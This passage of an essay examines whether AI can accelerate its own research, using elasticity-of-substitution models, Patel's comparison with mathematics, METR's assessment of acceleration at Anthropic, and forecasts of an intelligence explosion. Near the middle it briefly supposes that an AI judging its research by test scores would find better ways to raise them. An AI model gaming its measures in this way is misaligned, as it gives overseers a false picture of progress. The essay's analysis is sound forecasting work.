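If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, 1/*L* approaches zero and *Y* approaches 2, so even unlimited research labour would only double the pace of research. At σ = 1, the function becomes the square root of *L* × *K*, a form economists call Cobb–Douglas, and *Y* grows without limit as *L* does.

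| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

Small differences in elasticity have large effects at the bottom of the table. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. But the first four columns of output are almost the same when labour only doubles, so experience with slightly larger teams is of little use in predicting the effect of a vast increase.

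A low elasticity means that every idea needs a test of a certain size, no matter how clever the researcher is. If the elasticity is high, better researchers can make progress with less computing power. They might choose their experiments more carefully, find a bug before it ruins a run, or learn from a small model what others learn from a large one.

Fixed hardware weakens the feedback even without a ceiling. At an elasticity of 1, doubling labour raises research output by only 41 per cent, so labour must quadruple for output to double. If *r* measures the return to labour and computing power combined, it must then exceed 2, not 1, for progress to accelerate. The figure of 1.66 from Ho's best guess would fall short.

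More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments if the experiments can stay the same size, so a believer in the software explosion can reply that computing power for experiments isn't really fixed. But if researchers can trust a result only after a test that uses most of the company's chips, better algorithms will make the tested models stronger without allowing more tests.

Attempts to measure the elasticity run into the same difficulty. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted CES functions to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted all computing power for experiments equally, they got an elasticity of about 2.6, which implies that labour can easily replace computing power. When they measured it relative to the size of the largest training runs, they got about zero, which implies that labour can't replace it at all. Four companies are a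 small sample, and all of them hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the two effects.

Many forecasts assume an elasticity of 1, a convenient middle value and the lowest at which adding labour alone can raise output without limit. METR (2026) used the Cobb–Douglas function, which has this elasticity, in a July note on how much AI speeds up researchers. It mentioned that the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, assumes something similar for labour and computing power.

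### Whether AI research is like mathematics

The models above assume that AI can do AI research. Dwarkesh Patel thinks it soon will, because he thinks this research resembles the field in which AI has improved most. Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, quotes his argument at length.

1. Wherever people can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.
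2. AI research has checkable results too.
3. Much of it consists of trying a great many things persistently and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, which current systems do exceptionally well.

Therefore AI will soon match the best human AI researchers, and progress in algorithms will become far faster.

Patel adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed and never needs to stop. A week has 168 hours, about four times a person's working week, so he estimates that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work as a human one. Under the CES function, 50 times the labour on the same hardware would raise research output about sevenfold at an elasticity of 1, but not quite twofold at 0.5.

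Results are easier to check in mathematics than in AI research. A computer can cheaply verify a proof written in Lean, and the proof stays true. But a training method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train a large one. This is slow and expensive, so a company can't easily give an AI thousands of rounds of practice at full scale. Patel's comparison fits better for the parts of AI research that give quick results, such as making a program run faster without changing its output.

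The comparison also leaves out how researchers choose their questions. In METR's November tests, models designed evaluations that its staff considered useless, and OpenAI's agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at building training environments. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many such environments as companies have now. If these engineers still build environments badly, the additional ones will be worth much less than he thinks.

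According to The Decoder, Anthropic replies that most research doesn't need much inspiration. The company says that advances like the Transformer come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental work of the sort Claude now does well. Anthropic admits it is unclear whether today's methods could give a model the judgement needed for the rare big ideas. But it argues that progress would accelerate anyway, because each engineer would get far more done while people handled only a small percentage of the work.

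The work left to people would still limit the speed-up. METR's July note applies a Cobb–Douglas function to a similar question, with code and researchers' other work as the two inputs. If coding takes half their time and AI produces 16 times as much code, output rises fourfold. If code were a poorer substitute for the other work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of the 1 that Cobb–Douglas assumes, output would less than double.

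Even if Patel is right, the explosion might be uneven. An AI that judges its research by test scores will find better ways to raise them. It could become far better at mathematics and programming while its judgement of what a user wants improved slowly. Chalmers' reply still applies, since a superb AI researcher might invent a training method for the weak abilities too. But it would need some way to tell whether the method had worked.

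### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, they conducted about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which it could remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

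METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The published measurement behind this estimate is a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

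METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But this finding doesn't cover the computing power used by the AI agents that help with research and by the experiments they run.

The researchers guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. They thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic redacted the researchers' reasons for the estimate. Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on this study or see the full version.

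| Finding | METR's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress on benchmarks | 1.9 times as fast | Anthropic's private index, including unreleased models |
| Pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 or 3 | METR's judgement, largely from redacted evidence |
| Faster growth in training compute as the cause | Ruled out with confidence | Private data on training compute |
| AI's share of the current acceleration | About 80% | A guess, with the reasons redacted |
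| Speed-up that staff report | About 12 times | Informal polls and interviews |

METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Finishing one task twelve times faster does not make the whole company twelve times faster, and people judge their own speed poorly. In another survey, METR (2026) found that people reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who know of earlier studies in which people overestimated AI's help, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group.

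A new training method could also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found that the arrival of reasoning models made progress two to three times as fast on three of its four measures. The fourth, based on the WeirdML programming problems, showed no acceleration. METR's baseline period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't easily explain a further doubling. A later method might explain it, but an outsider couldn't tell whether people or Claude came up with that method.

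The comparison may overstate the acceleration in other ways. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to messier ones. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence but concluded that the pace had doubled.

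Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would help competitors go faster too. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies but depends on them for access, so some critics doubt that it can act as a check on Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

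KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A separate threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this second threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

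### From a doubled pace to a runaway one

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of overall progress is a bigger change than it sounds, because algorithms are only one source of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for that to happen: 3.2 times as fast with Genewein's figures, and 2.6 times with Ho's tenfold growth. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour and computing power matter equally, so research labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold.

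She adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. This brings her estimate for today to roughly tenfold. She compares it to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. The result is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, but such weak evidence can't confirm much. The estimate also depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5 with equal weights, research output can't rise more than twofold on fixed hardware, so a threefold rise would have required the company to give its researchers more computing power for experiments as well.

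Cotra writes that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, however, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

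Several forecasters have become more alarmed. Mother Jones reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even Paul Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has automated mathematics. He explained his reasons in lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026).

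A year earlier, most forecasters thought a large acceleration unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't show whether these forecasts were right, because it concerns benchmark scores at one company and the acceleration was probably less than threefold.

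Others think the feedback is much too weak to cause runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam (2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He relied partly on OpenAI's figures, which showed agents completing mainly short research tasks, and partly on the growing cost of each advance. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion. According to Noahpinion's summary, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

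Naam had also argued that he saw no sign of acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, weakens that argument, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could still see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make the acceleration clearer, but few people outside the company have seen their scores. Naam asked for better data and noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

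METR and Naam could both be right, because a doubled pace does not show that *r* is above the threshold. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving as a researcher, progress would speed up at first and slow again as the easy ideas ran out. In a runaway loop, the speed-up would have to keep growing. If Anthropic's pace went from twice the old rate to three and then four times, while its computing power grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence of a runaway loop. Only one estimate has been published so far, and its interval is wide enough to cover much of the difference between those rates.
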